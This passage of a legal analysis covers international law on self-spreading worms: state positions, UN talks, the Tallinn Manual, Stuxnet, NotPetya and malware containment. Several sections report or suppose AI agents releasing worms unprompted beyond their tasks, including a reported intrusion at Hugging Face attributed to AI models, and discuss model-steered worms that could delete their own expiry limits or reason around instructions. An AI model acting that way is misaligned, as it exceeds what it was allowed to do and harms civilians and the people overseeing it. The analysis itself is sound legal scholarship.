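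Many more governments have backed a common view. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position affirming that international law applies in cyberspace and that states must combat malicious operations by private groups, according to an extract in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Applicability of international law*. In November 2024 the Council of the European Union adopted a declaration on behalf of the EU and all its members. But only 17 NATO allies had their own national positions by early 2026, according to an expert paper summarised by the trade site ComplexDiscovery.

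At least two states directly address uncontrollable code in their national positions. Germany considers computer viruses "designed to spread their harmful effects uncontrollably" to be prohibited, because they cannot properly distinguish military from civilian systems. Costa Rica's 2023 position gives the release of such a virus as an example of a prohibited indiscriminate attack. Germany also holds that malware can reach a great many civilian computers without violating the principle of distinction, as long as it harms only a particular military target. Under this test, spreading widely is not enough to make a worm unlawful, so a worm built like Stuxnet would be more likely to be lawful than one built like NotPetya.

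The United States takes a similar view in the Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which is guidance for American forces. The manual gives a destructive virus programmed to spread uncontrollably within civilian internet systems as an example of an inherently indiscriminate weapon. This is more specific than anything the White House said about NotPetya.

Other states discuss control over a weapon's effects without mentioning self-spreading code. In extracts collected in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, Switzerland treats any weapon as inherently unlawful if its effects "cannot be limited" as IHL requires. France is more confident about control and argues that a state can configure a cyber weapon for a particular effect and confine it to a system identified beforehand. Austria wants lawyers reviewing a new cyber weapon to consider the specific environment where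 forces will probably use it.

Many passages are even more general. The IHL extracts from Australia, Canada and Japan in the Cyber Law Toolkit affirm that the law applies but do not discuss worms. Brazil asks states to consider the connections between military and civilian networks, a concern that clearly applies to worms. Finland thinks existing rules can solve most of the problems that cyber weapons raise, while Pakistan thinks the real debate is about how the rules apply.

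States also disagree about what counts as harm. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, contrasts restrictive and expansive national views on whether digital data are "objects" that international humanitarian law protects. Costa Rica holds that the protection of civilian objects covers civilian data. A state with a restrictive view could condemn NotPetya as reckless and still doubt that wiping a company's files is legally an attack.

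### The United Nations process

In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 states agreed on eleven voluntary norms for peacetime. These are statements of what responsible states should do, and breaking one is not in itself a breach of international law. Several of them bear on worms:

- States should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber acts.
- States should not conduct or knowingly support operations that intentionally damage critical infrastructure, contrary to their obligations under international law.
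- States should take reasonable steps to protect the supply chain and to prevent the spread of malicious tools.
- States should encourage the responsible reporting of software flaws.

No norm mentions self-spreading code, and the word "intentionally" leaves a gap. If a state aims a worm at one country and it disables a hospital in another, the state can argue that it never intended that damage. The norms on supply chains and software flaws fit the 2017 attacks better, because NotPetya spread through a corrupted software update, and both NotPetya and WannaCry used a flaw that an intelligence agency had reportedly kept secret.

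The 2015 report also noted the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction. But in June 2017 the next expert group failed to agree on how international law applies, and NotPetya broke out within days. Later UN groups kept the eleven norms and left them voluntary.

An open-ended working group, which every UN member could join, finished its final report in July 2025. IISD, an environment and development institute that follows UN negotiations, says the report outlined a permanent forum to continue the talks, with thematic groups on specific security challenges and on helping states build their defences. The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* lists the agenda of this forum, the Global Mechanism, as threats, norms,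 international law, confidence-building and capacity-building.

The older disagreements have continued in the Global Mechanism. Global Partners Digital's *First Organisational Session of the Global Mechanism on ICTs* (2026) attributes its design to long negotiations across deep geopolitical divisions, in which consensus often involved trade-offs. *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) reports that Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the first substantive session, from 20 to 24 July 2026. Ukraine and six Western governments blamed Russia for NotPetya, which may make them reluctant to take up its proposal.

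States discussed AI at the July session mainly as a tool for human attackers. In UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, the entry on AI lists France, Japan and Brazil among the states that saw it as a "force multiplier". They were concerned that AI finds software flaws automatically, speeds up operations and helps attackers with few resources. The entry does not mention an agent releasing code that nobody asked for. Delegations also wanted to avoid duplicating UN talks on AI governance. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but AI-released worms fall under both subjects, so both sets of talks could leave them out.

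The session took place as the Hugging Face intrusion was coming to light. OpenAI announced on the second day that its models were responsible, which was too late to affect most prepared statements. The next opportunity to discuss the incident is from 7 to 11 December 2026, when the thematic groups are due to meet. One of them covers emerging threats and the effects of new technology on critical infrastructure.

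A separate UN body has dealt with AI agents directly. The 40-expert Independent International Scientific Panel on AI devoted its first thematic brief to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 21 September 2026, the panel warned that a local failure could spread across national borders and that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, as Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) reports. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, is quoted in Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) as saying that three conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory": a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel gives scientific advice, so its brief is not evidence of what states accept as law.

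### Does the record leave the law unsettled?

A practice becomes customary law only if states accept it as legally binding, and sceptics can argue that the reactions to these worms show no such acceptance. Iran made no formal legal claim over Stuxnet. The states that condemned WannaCry and NotPetya had strong incentives to accuse those responsible of breaking the law, and several had government lawyers who could have drafted the accusation. If these states had believed that a clear rule existed, at least one would probably have named it.

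Others can reply that legal standards often begin as political condemnation. Different governments described two successive worms as "reckless" and "indiscriminate", and backed those words with sanctions and prosecutions. Germany and Costa Rica then described uncontrollable viruses in much the same terms as a matter of law. The accusing governments also objected to more than the harm done to the intended victims. Britain criticised how NotPetya was released and the disruption it caused across Europe, so it evidently expected states to contain the code they release.

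The second argument is convincing for armed conflict. The ban on indiscriminate attacks is already binding, and Germany and Costa Rica are only applying it to a new kind of weapon. It matters less that few states have mentioned viruses, because the general rule covers them. The remaining disputes are about which operations count as attacks and how much control is enough.

In peacetime, the sceptics have the better case. WannaCry shut down hospital services in a country that was not at war, yet the states that assigned blame for it named no rule against releasing it. Scholars have proposed a new norm against indiscriminate cyber operations partly for this reason. States may still rely on more general rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs, but these were not written with uncontrolled spread in mind, and the reactions to the three worms do little to clarify how they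 apply.

The precedents also cover only worms that people meant to release. A government that tells an AI agent to release a worm and takes no steps to contain it would be open to the same criticism as Russia. If the agent was told only to map a network and released a worm anyway, its government could say that it never chose to release anything. No state accused over these worms has tried that defence, since North Korea and Russia denied that the worms were theirs.

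## When does the law of armed conflict apply to a worm released by an AI agent?

International humanitarian law (IHL) applies to a worm only if an armed conflict exists, the release is part of that conflict, and someone bound by IHL is behind it. The rules on proportionality and precautions apply only if the operation is also an "attack". Most worms released by private users, and most released by agents unprompted, fail one of the first two conditions, so domestic law governs them instead. *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations* (Schmitt, 2017) explains that a private cyber operation cannot violate another state's sovereignty or break the ban on the use of force unless a state is legally responsible for it.

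### Is there an armed conflict?

An international armed conflict exists when two or more states engage in hostilities, but lawyers disagree about how much violence that takes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold IHL, says in its commentary on the Geneva Conventions that any dispute between states is enough if it leads armed forces to intervene, however short the fighting. On that view, a worm that starts a fire at a small military base could begin an armed conflict. Other lawyers require more violence or a longer exchange, and point out that states have not treated isolated border clashes as armed conflicts. The first Tallinn Manual says that cyber operations alone could start an international armed conflict, but its experts were divided over whether the damage from Stuxnet was enough.

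A worm that a state releases in peacetime could therefore trigger IHL on its own if it does serious physical damage. It is less clear whether IHL would apply if a military agent was told only to map a foreign network and released the worm unprompted, because the experts' examples involve operations that somebody chose to carry out.

The threshold is higher for a conflict between a government and an armed group, or between such groups. The violence must be protracted and reach a minimum intensity, and each armed group must have some organisation. An extortion gang whose agent locks the files of dental practices falls far short of this threshold.

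The answer may change if the gang fights for a state. Under a test from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a conflict is international if one state has "overall control" of an organised group that fights another state. The controlling state must help to organise, coordinate or plan the group's military actions; providing money and equipment is not enough. For individuals and loosely organised groups, the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved their actions afterwards. The Tallinn experts saw no definitive evidence of either in the cyber operations against Estonia in 2007.

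### Is the release part of the conflict?

The Tallinn experts agreed that, even during a war, IHL does not cover private activity unrelated to the conflict, such as a company stealing designs from a competitor in the enemy state. They disagreed about some state activity, such as a trade ministry stealing commercial secrets from an enemy company. Some experts would apply IHL because one party to the conflict is acting against the other. Others would not, because they think the theft has too little to do with the fighting.

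If the extortion gang only wants money, this condition excludes it even when its victims live in a war zone. It also excludes the logistics company whose agent writes a worm to install a software update, even if the worm spreads to an army supplier's network and stops fuel deliveries for a week. The army would suffer a military loss, but nobody released the worm to help the other side.

### Whom does IHL bind?

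IHL binds individuals as well as states and organised armed groups. In advice to civilian hackers, the ICRC (2023) stressed that the rules apply to anyone who conducts a cyber operation in the context of an armed conflict. They therefore bind a volunteer who sends an AI agent against the enemy's railways, just as they bind a military cyber unit.

The difficult case is a military agent that releases a worm unprompted during a war. The agent's mission links the release to the conflict, and IHL binds the unit that deployed the agent. The unit could still argue that it attacked nobody, since it never ordered a worm. But the usual definition of an attack depends on the consequences one could reasonably expect. NATO CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* notes that arguments for also requiring a purpose or motive to cause harm have not found wide support.

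An example in the Tallinn commentary slightly supports the view that the unit did not conduct an attack. A person who unknowingly forwards an email with a destructive attachment has not conducted an attack, but whoever originated the email has. When an agent writes the worm, however, there is no other person who originated it. If the unit had given the agent hacking tools and access to enemy networks, it could reasonably have expected something like this, and it makes sense to treat the release as the unit's attack. That conclusion would be much harder to defend if the agent's job was to schedule lorry repairs.

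### Rule 92 and loss of function

Rule 92 of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (Rule 30 in the first edition) defines a cyber attack as an operation, offensive or defensive, that is reasonably expected to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. An operation that opens a dam's floodgates is an attack because of the flooding downstream, even if the code does not damage the dam's computers. An operation that a firewall stops is still an attack if it would otherwise probably have caused this kind of harm.

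Worms often stop machines from working without breaking them. Schmitt records several views among the Tallinn experts about whether that counts as damage:

- Some thought that loss of function is never damage.
- The majority thought that it is damage if someone has to replace physical parts to restore the function.
- Within that majority, the experts were split over whether having to reinstall the operating system is enough.
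- A few thought that having to restore data is enough.

NotPetya left many computers unusable until their owners rebuilt the software, and the majority split on whether that kind of harm counts as an attack. If the fuel-depot worm ruins the pump controllers, most of the experts would call it an attack, but if a technician can restart the pumps in ten minutes, most would not.

States are divided too. The table summarises positions that NATO CCDCOE has collected.

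| State or body | Is loss of function enough without physical damage? |
|---|---|
| Israel | No, unless it is a link in a chain leading to physical damage, such as a power cut at a military airfield that makes an aircraft crash |
| Denmark | No, but foreseeable secondary damage counts |
| France | Yes, even if temporary, when the adversary has to act to restore the system |
| Germany | Yes, and harm to the information on a system also counts |
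| Costa Rica | Yes, even if temporary, and encrypting files with ransomware counts |
| Ireland | Yes, for networks and electronic systems |
| Italy | Yes, when it disrupts critical infrastructure |
| Switzerland | Not yet clear |
| ICRC | Yes, if the operation is designed to disable a computer or network |

Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, found that 24 states had mentioned the notion of attack in their national positions. They classed 12 as expansive, meaning that physical damage is not essential, and six as restrictive. The other six did not elaborate or wanted further study. These totals depend partly on interpretation. New Zealand's position includes loss of function "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic take this to mean permanent loss and class the position as restrictive, but NATO CCDCOE lists New Zealand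 among the states that do not require physical damage.

Israel's main argument is that states have never regarded electronic jamming or economic sanctions as attacks, although both can be very disruptive, and it sees no special rule for cyber operations. Ireland points to the law's purpose, arguing that if loss of function does not count, an operation that disables a civilian electricity or banking network might escape essential rules that protect civilians. Ireland's argument is stronger for worms, since a worm can disable thousands of civilian machines without physically damaging any of them. France's test also addresses much of Israel's concern, because it excludes jamming propaganda and flooding a website with traffic to take it offline. But most states have not taken a position, so the wider reading is not yet settled law.

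### Is data an object?

Attacks on civilian objects are unlawful, so it matters whether a file is an object. If it is, a worm that deletes files destroys objects, so it is an attack even if every machine keeps running.

Biggio and Kastelic found that only 11 states had addressed whether data counts as an object under the law of armed conflict. Seven say it does, including France, Germany, Austria, Colombia and Costa Rica. Israel and Denmark say it does not, because they define an object as something visible and tangible, but they accept that an operation against data can be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The other two want further study. The ICRC considers the question unresolved but argues that excluding essential civilian data, such as medical records and bank accounts, would leave a serious gap in protection.

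Biggio and Kastelic give the example of an army that plans to use file-wiping malware against the power supply of two data centres, one that runs military simulations and one that holds social security records. If the army expects the malware to start fires, the operation is an attack on either reading. If it expects only to delete data, the rules on proportionality and precautions in attack do not apply on the restrictive reading. Commanders would still have to take constant care to spare civilians, but they would not have to weigh the loss of the social security records against the military gain.

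Treating data as an object also gives an attacker a narrower target. The army could aim at the military files alone, and might have to if destroying the building would bring a similar advantage but endanger civilians more.

### Can infection alone be an attack?

Suppose the fuel-depot worm has reached 5,000 computers but has not yet shut down a pump. The Tallinn experts compared malware that waits for a date or an event to a land mine. When states negotiated Additional Protocol I, the general feeling was that laying a mine is an attack once it directly endangers somebody. Most of the experts therefore thought planting such malware is an attack if its intended consequences are serious enough, even if it never activates. Some thought the attack begins only when the malware activates.

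A worm with no payload may not count as an attack under the definitions used by Germany and Costa Rica, which include loss of function but exclude mere intrusion. On this basis, the tens of thousands of computers outside Natanz that Stuxnet infected but did not disrupt were not attacked.

Spreading can still do damage, as Slammer's traffic did. The closest case the Tallinn experts discussed is an operation that blocks email throughout a country without damaging the email system. Most of them did not consider this an attack under current law. A worm that runs its own model, like the one Guan and colleagues built, can also cause harm by taking over its victims' computing power. If the owner of an infected machine could not use it until someone removed the worm, the infection alone might satisfy France's test.

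The comparison with a mine works best for fixed code, because a mine already contains its explosive, while a model-steered worm may carry no destructive code until the model writes it. The worm's instructions are then the best guide to what it could be expected to do. A worm instructed to disable fuel pumps endangers them as soon as it arrives. If the instructions are only to map the network, infection looks more like espionage, unless the people who released the worm had reason to expect it to do more.

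### The civilian who launches an agent

Civilians lose their protection from attack for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities. A civilian hacker who does so may become a lawful target. Captured soldiers have immunity for lawful acts of war, but a captured hacker does not and may face prosecution. The ICRC's *Direct Participation in Hostilities* (2009) sets out three requirements, all of which an act must meet:

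- **Threshold of harm:** the act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or else to kill, injure or destroy people or objects that IHL protects from attack.
- **Direct causation:** there is a direct causal link between the act and that harm.
- **Belligerent nexus:** the act is specifically designed to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

This guidance is influential but not binding. Schmitt, who took part in the project, reports that the discussions were highly contentious and that many experts asked the ICRC to remove their names.

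Interfering with a military network meets the first requirement, but manipulating civilian networks without causing military effects or physical harm does not. The third requirement protects most people whose agents act unprompted. It concerns the objective purpose of an act rather than the person's state of mind, but the ICRC makes an exception for people who are unaware of their role, such as a driver who does not know that the vehicle contains a remote-controlled bomb. The warehouse manager whose update worm reaches an army network has an even stronger case for protection, because nobody designed that worm to help either side.

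A volunteer who deliberately sends an agent against the enemy may not meet the requirement of direct causation. Under the ICRC's test, the act must cause the harm "in one causal step". Building a bomb in a workshop is indirect participation, while planting and detonating it is direct. An act that does not cause the harm by itself still qualifies if it is an integral part of a concrete and coordinated tactical operation. Everyone in a drone team may therefore be participating directly, including the person who marks the target and the one who relays orders. Financing a war and general weapons design remain indirect participation, even if the fighting could not continue without them.

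### Three hacktivists

Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026), in *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, argue that this test breaks down when a civilian gives an agent only a goal. They compare three cases. In the first, a volunteer in the IT Army of Ukraine, a hacker group organised on Telegram, asks a language model to draft a script that floods Russian military systems with traffic, then edits and runs it. In the second, an agent proposes each step of a break-in and a hacktivist approves it. Saito and colleagues think both cases meet the test because a person still decides on and carries out the harmful acts.

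In their third case, the hacktivist tells a team of agents to find and exploit weaknesses in the network of a Russian military logistics provider, then leaves them to work unsupervised. For hours or days the agents explore the network, write code and adapt to its defences until they cause a disruption. Saito and colleagues know of no hacktivist who has done this in the war in Ukraine, but they consider the technical barrier low.

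Saito and colleagues conclude that the one-step test is not met, because the system makes many decisions between the launch and the harm. The integral-part test is not met either, because no other human takes part in the operation and because the operation isn't concrete when the hacktivist acts, since nobody has yet chosen the machines, the flaws or the order of events. The hacktivist is therefore only an indirect participant, in the same category as a weapons researcher. Saito and colleagues regard this as a bad result, because the hacktivist has deliberately sent a weapon against a military target.

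A mine or booby trap also acts after its user has left, and the ICRC's guidance lists both as direct causes of harm, along with timed devices and computer network attacks, regardless of distance in time or space. Saito and colleagues answer this objection by arguing that a mine carries out a decision its user has already made, as does an ordinary worm, whose rules for spreading and payload are complete at release. An agent given only a goal makes the important decisions later, using information that the hacktivist never saw.

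That difference is real, but it probably doesn't change the result. The ICRC treats loading bombs onto an aircraft for a particular attack as direct participation even if the crew will choose the target only during the flight, so a later choice of target does not make the earlier act indirect. Saito and colleagues could respond that a human crew makes that choice, so the example does not answer their point about missing human participants. But the ICRC developed the integral-part test for people whose acts cause harm only in combination with the acts of others, and the test is unnecessary for the hacktivist if launching the agent is already a direct cause. The one-step test separates people who inflict harm from people who build up the capacity to inflict it, and launching an agent against a named military network is much more like planting a bomb than assembling one.

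Saito and colleagues' argument is stronger when the instruction is vaguer. They rank instructions on a five-level scale, from a full plan that specifies the machine, the exploit and the time (level 1) to a bare objective that leaves the choice of targets and methods to the system (level 5). They put their third hacktivist's instruction at level 5. But that hacktivist named the organisation to attack, so the instruction looks more like level 4, where they consider the existing test contested but still workable.

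A true level 5 instruction would be to weaken the enemy's supply lines by any available means. The ICRC's guidance partly supports the paper's position here, because it treats preparing a general campaign of unspecified operations as indirect participation. A volunteer who releases a worm with such an instruction and lets it pick its own victims for a month is the best example of the gap the paper describes. To help with classification, the paper suggests that companies hosting agents log how specific each user's instructions were, but it concedes that hacktivists who run agents on their own computers would leave no such log.

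People who participate only indirectly in hostilities are still bound by international humanitarian law. The International Committee of the Red Cross tells all civilian hackers not to use malware that spreads automatically and damages military and civilian objects indiscriminately. This ban applies regardless of how the law classifies the person who launched the malware.

Even direct participation may last only a short time. Saito and colleagues argue that the phrase "for such time as" has nothing to refer to once the agent is working alone, but the launch seems a workable end point. For computer network attacks that involve no travel, the ICRC limits direct participation to carrying out the act and the preparations integral to it. On the most natural reading, a hacktivist who spends twenty minutes instructing an agent and then goes to bed is a lawful target only for those twenty minutes,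 even if the worm keeps spreading for a week. A hacktivist who stays at the keyboard to redirect the worm would remain a target for longer.

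## Can self-spreading code be aimed and contained as the law requires?

A worm can satisfy international humanitarian law (IHL) if the people who release it can aim its harmful effects at military targets and keep those effects within limits. Harmless copies on civilian computers do not make it unlawful. By this test, Stuxnet was probably a lawful kind of weapon, while the release of NotPetya was indiscriminate. A worm steered by an AI model is harder to assess. The model might spare civilian machines that fixed code would damage, but a lawyer who reviews the worm before release cannot examine choices the model has not yet made.

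### Three kinds of indiscriminate attack

Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I defines three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- **Unaimed attacks:** the attacker does not direct the attack at a specific military objective.
- **Unaimable weapons:** the attacker uses a method or means of combat that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
- **Uncontainable weapons:** the attacker uses a method or means of combat whose effects nobody can limit as IHL requires.

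In each case, the attack must also be of a nature to strike military and civilian targets without distinction. The rules on attacks that are not aimed and weapons that cannot be aimed apply the principle of distinction, while the rule on weapons that cannot be contained concerns controllability.

Suppose an army wants to cut off the enemy's fuel. If the army could limit a worm to the fuel depots but sends it to every company in the country, the attack is unaimed. A worm is unaimable if it infects computers at random and cannot be set to do otherwise. It is uncontainable if, after hitting the depots, it inevitably spreads to hospitals and wrecks their computers.

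The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks*, part of its study of customary law, concludes that the definition binds all states, both in wars between states and in civil wars. The study found no official practice to the contrary. States adopted Article 51 by 77 votes to one, with 16 abstentions. France voted against it because it thought the paragraph containing the definition was so complex that it would hamper defence against an invader. It later ratified the Protocol without a reservation to the definition.

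The rule on uncontainable weapons is the least developed of the three parts of the definition. A separate treaty on mines and booby traps repeats the other two but omits this one. The ICRC concedes that the rule does not specify what limits IHL requires. Based on what states have said and done, it thinks the rule covers weapons that will probably hit soldiers and civilians alike and whose effects nobody can control after release, either in how far they reach or in how long they last.

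### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A weapon that is indiscriminate by nature is unlawful wherever a state uses it. Other weapons are lawful in themselves, but people can use them unlawfully, as when a soldier fires a rifle blindly into a crowd. *Tallinn Manual 2.0* covers cyber weapons that are indiscriminate by nature in Rule 105 and attacks that nobody directs at a lawful target in Rule 111. These were Rules 43 and 49 in the first edition. Schmitt explains that the experts modified several of the original rules, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 10*, a worked example for lawyers, quotes key passages of the Rule 105 commentary that match the first edition word for word.

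The experts set a high bar for violating Rule 105. In the first edition's commentary, Schmitt explains that the rule bans "shots in the dark", where it is impossible to predict whether the code will strike a military objective or a protected computer, but not weapons that are merely imprecise. In the experts' example, malware also breaks the rule if it can target a military network but will inevitably spread from there into civilian networks and do harm that the attacker cannot control. If the attacker can limit the effects in some circumstances, the malware is not unlawful by nature.

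The harm also has to be serious enough to count as collateral damage. Code that spreads uncontrollably but is harmless or merely annoying does not break Rule 105.

The experts struggled to think of any cyber weapon that would break this rule. Even code that cannot distinguish between targets could be lawful if an attacker put it into a closed military network, where it would be unlikely to reach civilians. They kept the rule because the technology was advancing so fast.

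Rule 111 is more likely to matter in practice. The experts imagined an attacker who hides malicious code in a picture on a public website, knowing that both soldiers and civilians visit it. The attacker could have aimed the code but chose a method that damages any vulnerable computer whose user opens the page. The experts agreed unanimously that an attack is also unlawful if the attacker cannot aim the weapon or limit its effects in the particular circumstances. They illustrated this with malware that disables a type of industrial control system:

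- An attacker who installs it from a flash drive on a military base, where it affects only the intended system, acts lawfully.
- An attacker who leaves infected drives at cyber conferences, hoping that one will reach a base, does not, because the drives will more than likely disable civilian systems too.

An indiscriminate attack is unlawful even if a firewall stops it. To judge whether an attack is indiscriminate, the experts would look at the kind of system at risk, the weapon, how well the attack was planned and any sign that the attackers did not care whom they hit.

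A related rule forbids attackers from treating several separate military targets as one if this harms civilians. The experts considered the example of two military servers in a large, mostly civilian data centre. If an attacker can shut down the cooling for those two servers alone, it may not do so for the whole building, even if the civilian damage would be proportionate.

The US Defense Department and the few national positions that address self-spreading code, such as Germany's and Costa Rica's, treat uncontrollable viruses as indiscriminate. Germany's wording may be stricter than the Manual's, because it makes no exception for closed networks. Germany also wants experts to assess possible indiscriminate effects throughout mission planning, since cyber attacks are complex and very likely to affect civilian systems. In July 2026 the ICRC was still urging states to build a shared understanding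 of how IHL applies to cyber operations, according to CADE's *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations* (2026).

### Stuxnet and NotPetya

The Tallinn experts gave "Stuxnet-like malware" as an example of code that does not break Rule 105, because it spreads widely but damages only specific enemy equipment. The details of Stuxnet's payload support them. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation of Cyber Weapons* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013), a survey from the US military academy at West Point, reports that the payload acted on only two types of Siemens controller, and only when they were connected to frequency converters from one Iranian or one Finnish manufacturer. One type of controller had to have at least 33 converters attached, and the other had to have six groups of 164.

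Stuxnet's limits on spreading were much less successful. The worm was supposed to delete itself from a USB stick after three infections, and also to delete itself after 21 days, but neither limit worked. Raymond and colleagues attribute its spread to other countries, and its discovery, to this error.

Stuxnet's payload matters more legally than its failed limits on spreading. Outside Natanz, the worm was inert on machines that did not match its target, although removing it cost money. CCDCOE's *Scenario 28* takes the view that financial losses alone are not damage to civilian objects. On that view, a worm can escape its makers' control, as Stuxnet did, and still comply with the rule on containment.

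A lawful kind of weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack. Iran has always described its nuclear programme as peaceful. If an armed conflict existed at the time, the attackers would have needed to show that the enrichment plant was a military objective.

NotPetya is at the other extreme. The attackers spread it through a widely used accounting program, and its payload made files unrecoverable on ordinary office computers. If the release was part of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, and if the damage was serious enough to count as an attack, the attack was unaimed. The release closely resembles the experts' example of the picture on a public website. Some of the accounting program's users may have supplied the Ukrainian army, but the attackers chose a route that reached every user.

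It is less clear whether NotPetya was also unlawful by nature, but the better view is that it was. A weapons reviewer has to judge a weapon by its normal expected use, and NotPetya's creators evidently expected to release it through commercial software. On a literal reading of the Tallinn commentary, the code might still satisfy Rule 105, because an attacker could have put it into a closed military network. The release was indiscriminate either way, but the answer matters to a state deciding whether it may develop or keep such code.

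### Mines and germs

Navies had a similar problem with drifting mines, which can float away from a battle and sink any ship they touch. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines allowed unanchored contact mines only if they became harmless within an hour after whoever laid them lost control of them. It required anchored contact mines to become harmless as soon as they broke loose.

A 1996 treaty on land mines went further and set failure rates for anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Stuxnet's 21-day limit did not work at all, so a mine with the same defect would have been unlawful.

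The ICRC, drawing on a US Air Force manual, gives biological weapons as its example of weapons that can't be contained. An army can direct a germ at enemy soldiers, but the infection then escapes its control and may spread to civilians. States responded with a 1972 treaty that completely bans developing and possessing biological weapons.

A worm copies itself, as a germ does, so the amount an attacker releases is a poor predictor of the harm. But a programmer can give a worm an expiry date or a list of permitted targets, which makes the law on mines a more useful precedent than the law on biological weapons. No treaty yet requires worms to have such limits. CCDCOE notes that IHL contains no specific prohibitions on cyber capabilities, so reviewers must apply the general rules.

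### Limits built into past malware

Raymond and colleagues surveyed 18 pieces of malware released between 1982 and 2012 and found that even the earliest contained some limits. Malware writers often added these limits for selfish reasons, such as avoiding detection, but a military programmer could use the same methods to protect civilians.

| Limit | Example | How it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Check for earlier infection | Morris worm (1988) | Avoided infecting the same machine twice, but deliberately skipped the check one time in seven |
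| Cap on copies | Melissa (1999) | Sent itself to only 50 entries in a victim's address book |
| Expiry date | Welchia (2003) | Stopped running on 1 January 2004 |
| Excluded group | Conficker (2008) | The first version avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout |
| Target check | Stuxnet (2010) | Activated only on particular industrial equipment |
| Remote removal | Flame (2012) | Its operators could send an instruction that wiped it from a machine |
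| Locked payload | Gauss (2012) | Tried to decrypt its payload with a key calculated from the victim's own settings |

Most of these limits are passive, meaning the code checks its surroundings and follows rules written in advance. Flame's remote removal is active, because a person decides when to use it. A passive limit works without an internet connection but cannot handle situations its author did not foresee. An active limit lets people respond to surprises if they notice the problem in time and can still reach the code.

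Raymond and colleagues conclude that attackers can craft cyber weapons to affect only specific systems, greatly reducing unwanted damage. They admit that mistakes will always be possible and that control is limited by the quality of the intelligence behind it. They add that removing self-propagation would allow more precise targeting, but attackers would then usually have to trick someone into opening a file or clicking a link.

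Cobb and Lee (2014), in *Malware is Called Malicious for a Reason*, are much more sceptical. Both worked for the security company ESET, and drew on a list of twelve objections to "good" viruses that antivirus researchers had compiled in 1994. The list includes lack of control, compatibility problems and the difficulty of fixing a bug after the code is released. Cobb and Lee doubt that any programmer can rule out unexpected events that interfere with a virus's control mechanisms. They ask what happens if the target changes its software just before or after the attack. Commercial software companies test their products extensively, and still have engineers standing by at every launch to deal with unforeseen problems.

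The history of worms partly supports both sides. Robert Morris included a limit in the 1988 worm but underestimated how fast it would spread, and it disrupted much of ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. Stuxnet's limits on spreading also failed, but its target check appears to have worked on a very large number of machines. Since the law permits imprecise weapons, Cobb and Lee's objections do not show that every military worm would be unlawful. But they are a good reason to put the most reliable limits on the payload, because a worm that spreads too far does little harm if its payload stays inactive.

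A kill switch, which stops a worm from spreading further, can also help. CCDCOE discusses an imaginary worm that looks for a controller used to service military equipment. On other machines, the worm briefly slows the computer, tries to spread and then shuts down. CCDCOE considers the worm lawful by nature if this is a mere inconvenience, and thinks an effective kill switch would strengthen the case for its lawfulness. But relying on a kill switch is risky, because WannaCry had already disrupted hospitals before a researcher triggered its kill switch.

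A limit need not be perfect. In CCDCOE's other example, a state builds a worm designed to activate only on an enemy command system, but expects a moderate likelihood that the worm will spread and damage civilian computers anyway. CCDCOE still treats the operation as an attack on a military objective, and weighs the civilian damage under the separate rule on proportionality.

### When a model chooses the targets

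Programmers aim a fixed worm before release by writing conditions into its code. With a model-steered worm, people give an instruction and the model selects the machines that fit it. If the instruction is to disable the computers that control the enemy army's fuel depots, the attacker has directed the worm at a military objective, and the model only has to find it. An instruction to weaken the enemy by any available means does not identify a military objective. A commander who gave it would have great difficulty showing that the attack was aimed, even if the model selected sensible targets.

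A capable model might distinguish targets better than fixed code can. Stuxnet's check relied on technical details, so it would fail if a civilian site used the same equipment as the military one. CCDCOE's checklist for reviewers therefore includes the probability of finding the target controller on a non-military machine. A model could read maintenance records, user names and messages, and find that the controller it has reached runs a hospital's generator. It could also detect that an army had moved out of a building since the last intelligence report. This would partly answer Cobb and Lee's question about targets that change at the last minute.

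Better discrimination would also increase what the law requires. The rule about the two military servers applies when attacking them separately is technically feasible. An army with a model that can reliably pick out the military machines in a mixed data centre could not lawfully use a cruder worm that damages every machine there.

But the published experiments offer little evidence that models can do this. Guan and colleagues did not test whether their worm's model could tell military computers from civilian ones. An enemy could also plant false records to mislead the model. Anthropic found that agents built on the same model tend to make the same choices, so if one copy mistakes a pharmacy's stock system for an army depot's, hundreds of others may do the same.

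Containing a worm is harder than aiming it. An expiry date gives little protection if the worm can delete it from its own code, and an instruction to spare hospitals gives little if the model can reason its way around it. The safest limits are therefore ones the worm cannot alter or bypass, like those that Guan and colleagues used.

A military unit could do something similar in two ways. It could release the worm only inside a closed military network, but the unit would then have no connection through which to stop the worm. Or it could run the model on its own server and switch the server off if something went wrong, but the worm would need to stay in contact with that server, which would make it easier to detect and block. Switching off the model would also not stop any ordinary self-copying code that the worm had already written.

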